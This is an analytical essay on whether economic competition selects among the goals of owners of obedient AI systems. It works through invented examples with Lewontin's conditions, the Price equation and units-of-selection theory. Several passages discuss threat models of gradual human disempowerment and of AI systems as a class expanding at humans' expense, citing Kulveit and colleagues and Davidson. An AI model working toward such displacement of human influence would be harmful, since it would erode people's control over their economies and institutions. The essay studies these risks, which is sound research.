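# Does competition select among the goals of AI owners? Transmission of goals and the unit of selection

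## The question and the conditions for selection

Selection among the goals of AI owners is a hypothesis about what happens once AI systems do most of the world's work. Even if every system faithfully serves its owner, owners will want different things, and some goals leave more resources for growth than others. If those differences last, or pass to other people, most resources could end up with owners whose goals favour growth, even though nobody chose that outcome. The idea borrows its logic from evolutionary biology, and it depends on whether the conditions that biologists set for natural selection are met.

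In an invented example, four owners each start with 100 units of capital and an identical, perfectly obedient AI that earns 10% a year on whatever its owner leaves invested. Ana wants to be as rich as possible and reinvests everything. Bruno wants to build an enormous telescope in forty years, so until then he reinvests everything too. Carla wants a comfortable life for her family and spends half of each year's return. Dev wants to keep a wetland alive, which costs him the whole return every year.

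After thirty years, Ana and Bruno hold about 1,745 units each, Carla holds 432, and Dev still has his original 100. Dev is no poorer than when he began, and his wetland is fine, but his share of the total has fallen from a quarter to about 2.5%. If something all four want comes up for sale, such as the land upstream, he will lose the auction.

### Why obedience does not settle whose goals prevail

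"Obedient" needs a more exact meaning. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) counted an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific name "intent alignment". The definition concerns motive, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them still counts as aligned. It doesn't cover knowledge or skill, which the four AIs in the example have in equal amounts. Christiano also set aside the question of what is right to do, and he admitted that "what the operator wants" is imprecise. The phrase is even less precise when the operator is a company with thousands of shareholders.

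An AI's principal, or "owner" in everyday language, is the person, group or institution whose goals the AI is meant to serve. Whether firms and states are principals in their own right is an open question. A principal's goal is what it ultimately wants resources for, and its strategy is how it gets and uses them. Ana and Bruno have different goals but the same strategy, and their accounts were indistinguishable for thirty years.

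Strategies are fairly easy to change. Carla could save heavily now and treat her family later, if her goal allows waiting. Dev's goal doesn't allow it, because a wetland left dry for thirty years can no longer be saved. Competition affects a goal only through the strategies that the goal requires or rules out.

Intent alignment takes the goal as given, whatever it is. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a fully aligned system will therefore optimise for bad outcomes if the people it serves have thoughtless or malicious goals. Such a system would also pursue goals that are merely expensive. Obedience probably strengthens the link between what an owner wants and what happens to the owner's money. Employees weaken that link when they stall or take a little money for themselves, and a perfectly obedient AI would do neither.

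Labour is distinct from the values that direct it and from the things valued. Dev's AI does the work, Dev's concern for the wetland directs it, and the wetland is what he values. In most people's lives today the three are closely linked, since a baker does her own work for her own ends and her own welfare is a large part of those ends. AI can separate them. Humans might be useless as workers and still lose nothing in this particular competition, because a machine can labour on their behalf. But the directing values may themselves slow growth. Dev's values lowered his annual growth rate by ten percentage points, and a better AI cannot remove that reduction, because he wants to spend the money on the wetland.

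### Gradual disempowerment and a reply to it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that obedient AI might not be enough in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their name for a slow loss of human influence without a sudden machine takeover. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these systems run on human labour and thought. (In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and labour's share is around 60%.) Once AI replaces human labour, these systems no longer depend on people's work, and voting and shopping have less influence too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to companies that do not, and economic power then brings influence over politics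 and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, since society as a whole can drift away from human interests while each AI follows its own local instructions.

This argument includes a claim about selection, that people who don't resist the pressure to cut humans out will eventually replace those who do. But the selection it describes acts on a practice, handing work and decisions to machines, and all four owners above have already handed over everything. The claim extends to goals only if owners with different goals also grow at different rates, and continue to do so.

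Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI risk, doubted the larger conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presented as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper, he argued that although wages may vanish, some humans (a small fraction, he granted) will still own capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income is capital income and goes to people. If AIs do earn wages, cheap extra computing power could push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. He therefore found the story convincing only in versions that involve misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He guessed that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also asked why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies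 would compete so viciously that they lost control themselves, when truthful AI advisers would be warning them throughout.

Even if Davidson is right about all of this, Dev's share still shrinks. Human ownership means that some humans stay in charge, but it doesn't determine which ones, or whether their goals are the reason. Davidson's doubt about the strength of the pressure also applies here, because four owners who can see how growth is changing their shares might agree to do something about it.

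He also made the best case he could for the other side, which is more useful here than his objections. He imagined some twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI that is mildly misaligned but not power-seeking. In his scenario, cautious people start fewer AI companies, so they come to control less. Those who do take part want to feel that they are acting sensibly, so they change their ideology to fit. The first effect is a difference in growth between people with different values, while the second is a change within one person. Both push the same way in his scenario, though they need not. The Price equation, a formula biologists use to break evolutionary change into parts, counts them in separate terms.

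Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse and leaving out conflict and organised resistance. The same criticism applies to the example of the four owners. Dev's neighbours could pass a law protecting wetlands, or tax Ana. The 10% return was an assumption, and people in any real society would fight over it.

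### Lewontin's conditions

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ in their traits (variation). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations (heritability). While all three hold, the population changes.

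Lewontin's principles do not require genes, and he said outright that the resemblance between parents and offspring could be cultural. They do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Likewise, the mix of owners' goals can shift without Ana and Carla ever bidding against each other. Because the principles apply to anything that varies, reproduces and inherits, AI systems themselves are also candidates for selection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that lineages of models increasingly meet the conditions, while *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) counters that people select AI for usefulness, which favours flattery over domination.

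*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) amends the conditions for selection so that the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height no longer helps by then. For owners, this means the wish to accumulate has to carry over, but the circumstances that made accumulating advantageous do not have to.

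He also showed that counting offspring can mislead. If one type of cell splits in two after a day and another after two days, every individual has exactly two offspring, but the first population grows by a factor of 2 a day and the second by about 1.41. An owner's fitness is therefore best understood as a growth factor over a period: 1.10 a year for Ana and Bruno, 1.05 for Carla, and 1.00 for Dev. It is separate from merit, so Dev could run the best wetland in the world and still have a fitness of 1.00. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) makes the same distinction for organisations, where a group can perform very well and still have low fitness because its structure keeps its practices from spreading.

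Selection on goals stops if any one of the conditions is missing. If all four owners wanted what Dev wants, for example, there would be no variation in goals. One of them might find cheaper pumps, reinvest the savings and hold most of the capital after thirty years, but all of it would still be used for wetlands. Competition would have sorted the owners only by how well they manage money.

If Ana and Bruno are the only owners, there are no fitness differences. Their goals differ greatly, but each still has half of the capital after thirty years. With only two owners, a single bad investment could make their shares unequal, but that would be drift, a change due to chance.

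In the next case, all four owners are present again, but their goals are not heritable. At the start, the average reinvestment rate, weighted by capital, is 62.5% of the return. By year thirty it has risen to about 92%, because Ana and Bruno hold a larger share of the capital. All four then die, and their estates go to heirs whose goals are drawn from the original mix, regardless of what the previous owner wanted. The expected average returns to 62.5%, so the succession erases the effect of thirty years of differences in growth. Real heirs presumably take after their parents to some extent. Transmission fidelity is the fraction of an owner's difference from the average that the successor keeps, and in this example it is zero.

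Until the funerals, though, nobody in the story had a successor, so it is debatable whether that part counts as selection. Godfrey-Smith considered a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another and no one reproduces. He thought it largely right to call this part of evolution by natural selection, but not all of it. Some of the disagreement is about how the term is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry distinguishes a narrow use, for one contributor to Darwin's process, from a "capacious" use that covers the full cycle, including inheritance.

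*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) goes further by replacing Lewontin's survival and reproduction with differential persistence. It also adds a limit on variation, because changes cannot build on one another if features change too fast. This version suits owners better than the biological one. A foundation that keeps one purpose for three centuries needs no heir, since its constancy serves the same function as heredity.

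The limit on variation matters even for owners who never die. Ana's capital takes about fifteen years to double relative to Carla's. If Carla switches between saving and spending every five years, she hardly has a stable goal for the growth gap to act on.

### How a goal lasts or spreads

An owner's goal can keep or expand its control over resources through survival, imitation, takeover, inheritance or mandate. Survival is the simplest case, in which Ana stays alive and keeps the same goal while her capital compounds.

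Imitation needs no transfer of property. Carla sees how well Ana is doing and starts to save like her, perhaps because she has come to want what Ana wants, or only so that she can do more for her family later. Ana's goal has spread only in the first case. In the second, Carla has copied just her strategy, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two cases apart. Imitation may also work against the goals that growth favors. Davidson expected people to copy those who visibly flourish, so if Ana lives on rice in order to reinvest, she may have no imitators.

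In a takeover, resources come under a different goal without anyone changing their mind. When Ana buys Carla's company, she gains corporate control, which is the power to appoint the management and so to set the company's goals. The company's AI then works for Ana. Carla still has her own goal and can pursue it by spending the purchase price on her family.

An heir receives the owner's resources but may not share the owner's goal. An owner can try to preserve the goal through a mandate, as when Bruno leaves written instructions for the telescope that others carry out after his death. Human trustees grow old, argue and reinterpret their instructions. An obedient AI might follow them as written for far longer, provided that the law lets them stand and someone keeps paying for the electricity.

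### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can predict how fast the mix of goals shifts for given growth rates and a given fidelity of transmission, and how much chance alters that shift when there are four owners instead of four million. The rates themselves have to come from evidence such as company and family records, which can supply them to some extent because they show which firms lasted, which ones rivals bought, and what heirs did with the money. These records are much weaker evidence of what people wanted. Ana's and Bruno's accounts, for example, are identical until the year the telescope goes up. Nearly all such records also come from a world in which owners depended on human employees.

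Experiments can distinguish copying a strategy from adopting a goal, because the experimenter controls what participants stand to gain and what they see of one another. However, the stakes are small and the time horizons short. With AI systems, researchers can observe copying directly by comparing a model or an instruction with its later versions, but little time has passed in which the systems' owners could die, sell or change their minds.

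## The Price equation applied to owners and firms

The Price equation separately measures the two effects in Davidson's scenario, differences in growth between people and changes in values within each person. George Price published it in 1970 and soon extended it to populations made up of groups and to continuous time (*The Mathematics of Evolution*, 2022). The equation holds for any numerical trait in any population whose members grow or shrink, so it applies to owners of capital without adjustment.

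### Deriving the equation

Suppose someone records every owner's holdings and habits at two dates. Let q be an owner's share of all resources at the first date, z the trait being studied (here, the fraction of the return that the owner reinvests), and w the factor by which the owner's resources grow between the two dates. The average trait, Z, is the sum of q × z over all owners, and the average growth factor, W, is the sum of q × w. An owner with half of the resources therefore has half of the weight in Z. Z describes what happens to the average dollar, which may differ a lot from what the average person wants.

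By the second date, the owner's share has become

q′ = q × w / W

so an owner who grows exactly as fast as the total keeps the same share. The trait may have changed too, by an amount Δz, because the owner had a change of heart or left everything to a nephew. If Σ means "add up over all owners", the change in the average trait is

ΔZ = Σ q′(z + Δz) − Σ qz = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′Δz

The sum with (q′ − q) measures the effect of changes in shares with every trait held at its old value, and the sum with Δz measures the effect of changes in the traits, weighted by the new shares.

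The next step is to replace q′ in both sums. Since q′ − q equals q(w − W)/W, the sum over changing shares becomes Σ q(w − W)z, divided by W. Statisticians call that sum the covariance of w and z. It is positive when owners with a high z tend to grow faster than average, negative when they tend to grow more slowly, and zero when there is no such tendency. The sum over changing traits becomes the weighted average of w × Δz, also divided by W. With E for "weighted average", the result is

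ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

The part with the covariance is the selection term, and the part with Δz is the transmission term.

The algebra is short, but Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the definitions need care. The new share q′ is the share of later resources that descend from the original owner, regardless of who now holds them or what the new holder wants. Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, count a firm's spin-offs among its descendants. After a merger, they divide the combined firm between the two original firms in proportion to their initial sizes. Under that rule, when Ana takes over Carla's company, the change goes into the transmission term, because the capital credited to Carla now serves Ana's goal. Crediting the whole combined firm to Ana would put the same change into the selection term. Owners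 who start from nothing have no ancestor at the first date, so Andersen and Holm add separate terms for entry and exit.

### Three owners and an heir

Three new owners, Elif, Farid and Greta, have equally good AIs that earn 50% over several years. An owner who reinvests a fraction z of that return has a growth factor of 1 + 0.5z.

| Owner | Share before | Fraction reinvested | Growth factor | Share after |
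|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | 50% | 0.2 | 1.10 | 45.3% |
| Farid | 30% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 30.9% |
| Greta | 20% | 0.9 | 1.45 | 23.9% |

At the start, the average share of returns reinvested, weighted by capital, is 0.43. Total capital grows by a factor of 1.215. The covariance between growth and reinvestment is 0.036, and dividing it by 1.215 gives a selection term of about 0.030. The average therefore rises from 0.43 to about 0.46, although none of the three owners has changed. If every owner counted equally, the average would be 0.53 at both dates.

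The covariance is also the product of two simpler quantities, the slope of growth on the trait (0.5 here) and the variance of the trait (0.072). Andersen and Holm describe the variance as the fuel of selection and the slope as the intensity with which selection uses it. If either is zero, so is the selection term. Selection also burns its fuel in the long run. If nothing else changes, Greta ends up with almost everything, the average approaches 0.9, and there is nobody left to select against. (The variance first rises a little, to 0.077, because the fastest grower started out the poorest.)

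Now suppose Greta dies at the end of the period, and her heir reinvests only 0.43. Δz is −0.47 for her line and zero for the other two, so the transmission term is 0.2 × 1.45 × (−0.47)/1.215, or about −0.11. This outweighs the selection term of +0.03, which comes from the differences in growth among all three owners, and the average falls to about 0.35, well below where it started.

The growth factor of 1.45 makes the loss larger. Had Greta's fortune only kept pace with the total, the same heir would have lowered the average by 0.094 instead of 0.112. The more successful a fortune has been, the more its next holder's goals matter. Frank (2011) makes the same point about parents in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, since a parent who reproduces little contributes little to the average change in transmission. For selection to outweigh this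 loss, Greta's heir would have to reinvest at least 0.78, which means keeping about 74% of Greta's difference from the original average.

The average fell below 0.43 partly because Elif and Farid are still alive and spending. If they too left everything to heirs who reinvest 0.43, the average would return to 0.43, as it did after the four deaths in the earlier example.

### How far change can accumulate

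One succession is only the beginning, and if heirs keep part of the difference each time, selection might still add up over centuries. A simple model shows how far it can go. Let D be the distance of the average trait from some fixed baseline, such as the habits of ordinary people. During each generation of owners, differences in growth push the average up by a constant amount S. At the succession, heirs then keep a fraction r (the transmission fidelity) of the distance from the baseline. The distance after one more succession is therefore

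new D = r × (D + S)

The average stops moving once the push and the loss are equal. Setting the new D equal to the old one gives

D = r × S/(1 − r)

| Fidelity r | D after five successions | Final D | Successions needed to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 S | 0.43 S | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 S | 9 S | 7 |
| 0.999 | 4.99 S | 999 S | 693 |

At a fidelity of 0.3, the cumulative change from selection never exceeds 43% of the change that selection produces in a single generation before succession. This ceiling is 21 times higher at a fidelity of 0.9, and over a hundred times higher again at 0.999. This is why measured fidelity, in families and in copied AI systems, matters so much to the hypothesis. But the difference is much smaller over any period that people plan for. After five successions, a fidelity of 0.999 has produced only about a third more change than 0.9. If a generation of owners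 lasts thirty years, change at a fidelity of 0.999 takes more than 20,000 years to reach half its ceiling.

The limit depends on S as well as on fidelity. S increases with the time that differences in growth operate before a succession, so an owner who lives (or a foundation that lasts) several times longer raises the limit even if heirs are as unreliable as before. The limit does not apply to an owner who never dies or changes, because there are no successions.

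The push cannot stay constant forever. With the three owners' S of 0.03, the formula gives a final average of about 0.44 when fidelity is 0.3 and 0.70 when it is 0.9. When fidelity is 0.999, it gives about 30, which is impossible because the fraction reinvested cannot exceed 1. The push would fade long before then, once nearly all capital belonged to people who reinvest nearly everything.

The fixed baseline is the more debatable assumption. It suits heirs who pick up their habits from schools, friends and television, in a society that the richest owners' goals barely influence. Heirs who grow up among other wealthy heirs might instead drift towards the current average among owners, weighted by capital. Heirs from both ends would then move towards the middle, but the average would stay where selection left it, so the gains would add up even at a fidelity of 0.3. The variance would shrink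 to r² of its former value at each succession (9%, for a fidelity of 0.3) unless heirs differ for reasons of their own. Low fidelity would therefore slow later selection by removing differences, while leaving earlier gains in place. Frank's biological version describes a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay, and for owners the size of the decay depends heavily on whom the heirs resemble.

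### How economists took up the equation

Economists did this kind of accounting before most of them had heard of Price. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose model of competing firms did much to start modern evolutionary economics, noticed that one of their results resembled a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher. Fisher's theorem links the rate at which average fitness increases to the variance in fitness. It follows from the Price equation in one line, because if the trait is the growth factor itself, the covariance of w with z becomes the variance of w. Among the three owners, that variance raises the average growth factor from 1.215 in one period to about 1.23 in the next, provided that none of them dies.

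The economist Stanley Metcalfe generalised the theorem into what he called the Fisher principle, in which average behaviour changes at a rate that depends on how varied behaviour is. He later remarked that evolutionary economists had been using the Price equation for years without realising it. Thorbjørn Knudsen used it in 2002 to rethink the role of habits and routines. In 2004 Andersen, in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, set out the version that suits this subject best, with each firm's share of capital as its weight and one plus its growth rate as its fitness. He renamed the transmission term the "innovation effect", since a firm's productivity may change through invention, imitation or learning while the firm stays in business. (Decompositions of industrial productivity use equivalent algebra, and selection often accounts for a fairly small share of the change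 in them.)

Price meant the equation mainly for theory and did not expect people to put numbers into it. Andersen and Holm think better data have changed this, because some countries now have something close to a census of their firms. They also apply the equation to the variance of a trait, not just its average. Selection can leave the average unchanged while it removes the extremes (stabilising selection) or favours both of them (diversifying selection). Among owners, for instance, the holdings of heavy spenders might shrink while the most aggressive investors ruin themselves. The average reinvestment rate might then hardly move, and an observer who looked only at the average would conclude that competition had no effect.

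Andersen recommends the equation only for fairly short periods, because the slope between trait and growth changes. Competition favours whoever expands fastest when there is plenty of room, but whoever copes best with crowding when the market is crowded. In the Nelson–Winter model, selection also weakens as an industry becomes concentrated, because firms with large market shares hold back investment to protect their profits. A very large owner might do the same, in which case the 0.5 in the three-owner example would be too high for the largest owner.

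### Competition inside firms and between them

A firm is itself a population of divisions, teams and plants. Andersen showed that the Price equation handles this by being applied to itself. At the level of firms, multiplying both sides by W gives

W × ΔZ = Cov(firm growth, firm average) + E(firm growth × change in firm average)

But the change in a firm's average is also a change in the average of a population, the population of its units. The Price equation therefore splits it in the same way, into a covariance across the firm's units and the changes inside each unit. Substituting this into the equation for firms gives

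W × ΔZ = Cov(between firms) + E(Cov within firms) + E(E(unit growth × change within unit))

Part of what looks like transmission at the level of the firm is selection among its units. Andersen illustrated this with industrial districts, where there is selection between districts and between the firms in each district, and innovation inside the firms.

The terms can work against each other, as in this example of two firms of equal size. Some units in each firm are restrained, which might mean turning down profitable work their owner would dislike, and the rest put growth first. Restrained units make up 80% of the first firm's units and 20% of the second's. Inside each firm, growth-first units grow 1.2 times as fast as restrained ones. The first firm also has an advantage that multiplies the growth of all its units by 1.5.

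| | First firm | Second firm | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Growth factor of restrained units | 1.5 | 1.0 | |
| Growth factor of growth-first units | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Overall growth factor | 1.56 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Restrained after | 76.9% | 17.2% | 51.5% |

Restraint becomes rarer within each firm but more common overall. The covariance between firms is 0.06, and the average covariance within firms is −0.04. Divided by 1.36, these contribute +0.044 and −0.029, which sum to the overall rise of about 1.5 percentage points. If the first firm's multiplier were less than about 1.36, the losses within firms would outweigh the gain between them.

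If all four growth factors stay the same, the restrained share rises to 53.2% after three periods, then falls, and is below 48% by the seventh. The growth-first units inside the successful firm grow fastest, by a factor of 1.8 per period, so they eventually outnumber all the others combined. They benefit from the firm's advantage without restraining themselves. If that advantage comes from restraint, for example because customers trust the firm, it would erode as these units spread.

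If the owner of each firm restored its original mix after every period, the loss within firms would disappear and restraint would rise to 54.4% instead of 51.5%. This takes constant supervision with human managers, but might take only one instruction with perfectly obedient AI managers. Selection would then act almost entirely between firms, on whatever their owners want.

*From Firms to Computation* extends the multilevel form to firms that employ AI agents. It divides selection within a group by type, with one covariance between fitness and performance among humans and another among AI systems. An AI system's fitness here includes how often the firm deploys it and how much computing power it receives. Two cross terms relate the fitness of humans to the performance of the AI systems they work with, and the fitness of AI systems to the performance of their human colleagues.

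These cross terms are hard to reconcile with the original equation. When a population contains two types, its covariance normally splits into the covariance within each type, weighted by that type's share, plus a term for the difference between the two types' averages. That last term would show whether AI systems as a class are expanding at the expense of humans as a class, which is arguably the most important thing to know. The extended equation replaces that term with the cross terms, so its parts need not add up to the total change. It may work better as a list of relationships worth measuring, though the paper leaves open how to measure the cross terms in real organisations.

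Its suggestion about governance is easier to use. Rules change payoffs, and so change which units grow. In the paper's worked example, two agents face a prisoner's dilemma, where each serves less jail time by betraying the other, whatever the other does. A rule adds a penalty that increases with an agent's record of betrayals. Once the penalty exceeds one year, cooperation becomes the better choice in every case. Such a rule spreads among firms only if its benefits exceed the cost of monitoring and enforcement. In the example of the two firms, a rule that halved the advantage of growth-first units, from 1.2 to 1.1, would raise restraint to 53.6% in one period. However, the trait the paper tracks is performance, and it has no separate term for the goals of the firms' owners.

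### Several traits at once

So far each owner has had one trait, but real owners have many traits that occur together. Bruno's share of all capital rose from a quarter to about 43% in thirty years. His wish for a telescope did not cause this, since Ana's capital grew exactly as fast and she did not want one. By the Price equation, there was still strong selection for wanting a telescope.

Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, borrowed a remedy from biologists who study selection in the wild. They measure the effect of each trait on growth while holding the other traits constant, which gives the trait's selection gradient, β. For two traits, and with no changes inside the firms, the average of trait 1 then changes by

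ΔZ₁ = β₁ × Var(z₁) + β₂ × Cov(z₁, z₂)

The term with β₁ is direct selection on the trait, and the term with β₂ is the change due to the trait's association with another trait. For the wish to build a telescope, β₁ is zero, so the whole increase comes from its association with saving.

A correlation between traits can even reverse the direction in which one of them changes. Suppose that generosity slows an owner's growth, with a gradient of −0.10, while patience speeds it up, with a gradient of +0.15, and that both traits have a variance of 1. If the correlation between them is 0.8, average generosity changes by −0.10 + 0.15 × 0.8 = +0.02, so it rises even though generosity itself slows growth. This happens whenever the correlation exceeds two thirds.

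Holm and colleagues tested the idea on simulated populations of 100 firms with three traits each. Selection worked against trait 1 and in favour of traits 2 and 3. In a typical run with uncorrelated traits, the average of trait 1 fell by 0.376. They then raised the correlation between traits 1 and 2 in steps, up to 0.95. In the run they report in detail at that level, the average of trait 1 rose by 0.079, although its selection gradient was −0.513. They attribute the rise to the correlation with trait 2. Their figures suggest that this correlation offset most of the direct selection but still left trait 1 falling by about 0.035, and that a chance correlation with trait 3 then added 0.115, turning the fall into a rise. This strengthens the general point that correlations between traits can reverse the effect of direct selection, because in a population of only 100 firms even a chance correlation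 was enough to change the direction.

The same problem explains why researchers had often failed to find that more profitable firms grow faster. An earlier draft of this work, *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014), suggests one reason is that growth depends on both profit and the willingness to reinvest it, and firms differ in both. A firm that expands quickly may also have to offer higher wages, which raises its costs. Owners' goals affect their willingness to reinvest, as in the example of Dev's wetland.

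This makes it risky to infer selection from the historical record. If a goal becomes more common among the rich, it may have helped them grow their wealth, or it may have been popular among people whose wealth grew for other reasons. A goal may also speed up growth and still fail to spread, because the people who hold it share an expensive habit. Adding more traits to the analysis helps only as far as someone has measured them, and an owner's ultimate goals are among the hardest traits to measure.

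### Bookkeeping and causes

The most common objection to the Price equation is that it doesn't explain anything, because it follows from the definitions of an average and a growth factor and no observation could contradict it. The biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield complained that people who use it are tempted to believe they have built a model when they have not. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice to score one more goal than the other team, which is always correct but doesn't help anyone win.

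Frank agrees that the Price equation is a mathematical tautology. He had called it one years earlier, without meaning it as a criticism. Much of mathematics rewrites the same thing in another form, which is useful if the new form makes something easier to see. He thinks the critics want a general theory to do the job of a specific model. A model that predicts more than the equation does so because it assumes more, and anyone can add the same assumptions to the equation.

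That defence seems right, but it also means that the equation alone cannot forecast. The equation was exactly true of the two firms in each of the seven periods, yet the later decline in restraint could not be predicted from the first period's +1.5 points without also assuming that the four growth factors stay constant. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) builds a fuller model by combining the Price equation for a trait's average with a second equation for its variance, and by assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Under those assumptions, the average and variance are enough to follow the population from one generation to the next.

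Van Veelen and colleagues also objected to the word "covariance", which in statistics usually refers to an estimate based on a sample. Andersen and Holm reply that the equation uses the covariance of a whole population, which is a fact about that population rather than an estimate. Their reply works if the data cover everyone. A study of a few hundred wealthy families would be a sample, so its selection term would have a margin of error.

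Identifying causes is harder than settling terminology. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) derives the Price equation from the rule that splits the change in a product into two parts, each of which changes one factor and holds the other fixed. Economists use the same rule to split the income gap between two groups into a part that goes with differences in, for example, education and a part that goes with differences in what education pays. Frank says explicitly that such a split is only a description until someone adds assumptions about what would happen if one factor changed alone. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) fits natural selection, Newton's method for finding the best value of a function, and the training of neural networks into one extended version of the equation. Because that version fits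 all three, it cannot show by itself which of them is taking place.

Even the size of the two terms depends partly on convention. When Greta's heir took over, the selection term was +0.030 and the transmission term was −0.112, because the calculation used the old traits for selection and the new shares for transmission. Using the new traits for selection and the old shares for transmission would give +0.011 and −0.094. The total is −0.083 either way, and the data give no reason to prefer either split. Anyone who attributes a percentage of a change to selection therefore has to say which convention they used.

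A causal reading also needs a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Frank cites Jun Otsuka, Samir Okasha and others, who use the formal methods of modern causal analysis to supply such claims. In the original example of the three owners, Greta's fortune grew by 45% because she reinvested 90% of her return. If she had reinvested only 20%, it would have grown by 10%, like Elif's. In another example, all three own land, and the price of Greta's happens to rise by 45% regardless of how much of the rent she spends. The shares, traits and growth factors could be identical in both examples, so the selection term would be +0.030 in both. But spending more would slow the growth of Greta's fortune only in the original example.

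## What the unit of selection could be

In the examples so far, each fortune had one owner, and the trait associated with growth belonged to that owner. Most large fortunes are more complicated. A company may hold the money, a charter may limit what the company can do, and an AI system may interpret the charter. Each of these has traits that could speed up or slow growth. The unit of selection is the entity whose traits vary, persist or are copied in ways that explain which outcomes become common. If that entity is the company or the AI, strong competition could change the world a great deal without favouring any particular owner's goals.

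### Replicators and interactors

Biologists have argued for decades over whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, partly because they were asking different questions under the same name. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins separated two roles. A replicator, such as a gene, passes its structure on to copies of itself, and a vehicle is the body that houses it. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull replaced "vehicle" with "interactor", an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) gives the example of a herd of deer, in which a swift deer that outruns predators is an interactor and the genes that make it swift are replicators. Copies of those genes survive in the deer's fawns after it dies.

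The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd later also asked which entity acquires adaptations and which one benefits. Among owners, different things can fill these roles. Suppose Bruno puts his fortune into a trust for the telescope. The trust is an interactor, because it makes the investments and can go bankrupt. The trust deed is a replicator if other wealthy stargazers reuse its text. Astronomers benefit. If the AI that manages the trust does well, other owners may run copies of it for purposes unrelated to astronomy.

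### Godfrey-Smith's scales

A population can meet each of Lewontin's conditions to a greater or lesser degree. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) therefore treats Darwinian processes as a family, with paradigm cases that most biologists would recognise at once and marginal cases that share only some of their features. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains three of the scales he uses to compare these cases.

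One scale is the fidelity of inheritance, and another is how far differences in fitness depend on individuals' intrinsic properties. Greta's saving is intrinsic, unlike a rise in land prices. The remaining scale is smoothness, which is high when small changes in a trait cause only small changes in fitness. Carla's spending is smooth because if she spends 51% of her return instead of 50%, her capital grows by 4.9% a year instead of 5%. The wording of a trust deed is much less smooth, because changing "may sell the land" to "must sell the land" could ruin the trust within a year.

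Selection works best in populations that score high on all three scales, and owners in a world of capable AI might not. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Darwinian models fit culture less well as power becomes more unequal. For example, a song may spread because a large record company advertises it, whatever its merits. He also expects the Darwinian pattern to vanish once people combine many sources of information and handle them too intelligently, as an heir with an excellent AI adviser would, because nobody then resembles one particular parent. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends his further claim that competition to reproduce is a core attribute of the paradigm cases. Owners who can all grow without getting in each other's way compete little in this sense.

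Shares can still shift in a marginal case, as Dev's share did without any offspring. But selection explains less of what happens in such cases, and luck, rank and deliberate choice explain more.

Reproduction is a matter of degree too. For Godfrey-Smith, it normally requires that a new individual appears, that particular existing individuals are the main cause of it, and that parent and offspring are of the same kind. This definition is hard to apply to some plants. Hundreds of aspen trunks that look like separate trees can grow from a single root system. The biologist Daniel Janzen went further and argued that all the dandelions descended from one plant through asexual seeds are a single individual, in effect "a very large tree with no investment in trunk".

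Firms and AI systems raise the same question about what counts as an individual. A new branch office is like another trunk of an aspen, part of an existing individual, while a spin-off with its own shareholders is closer to an offspring. A thousand running copies of one AI model could count as a thousand individuals or, like a population of genetically identical dandelions, as one. Accounts that weight everything by capital give the same result either way, because they measure only the growth in resources. But the choice affects what counts as a death, because switching off one copy kills an individual only if each copy is a separate one. Otherwise, the individual loses a part and survives.

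### Four candidates

The table applies these ideas to the four things most likely to be the unit.

| Candidate | What varies | What passes on | How faithfully | What dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human owner | Wants, and what they cost | Outlook, through upbringing and imitation | Loosely, since heirs also learn from other people | The owner, while the fortune goes on |
| Firm or other institution | Purpose, habits, willingness to reinvest | Staff, routines and equipment, through branches and spin-offs | Loosely, if its character depends on a few people | The firm in a bankruptcy, or only its purpose in a takeover |
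| Written mandate | Purposes and spending rules | The text | Exactly for the words, less so for their interpretation | The mandate, when a court sets it aside or the money runs out |
| AI's own values | Dispositions that training leaves behind | The model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | Exactly in a plain copy, less so after retraining | The values, once nobody runs or keeps the model |

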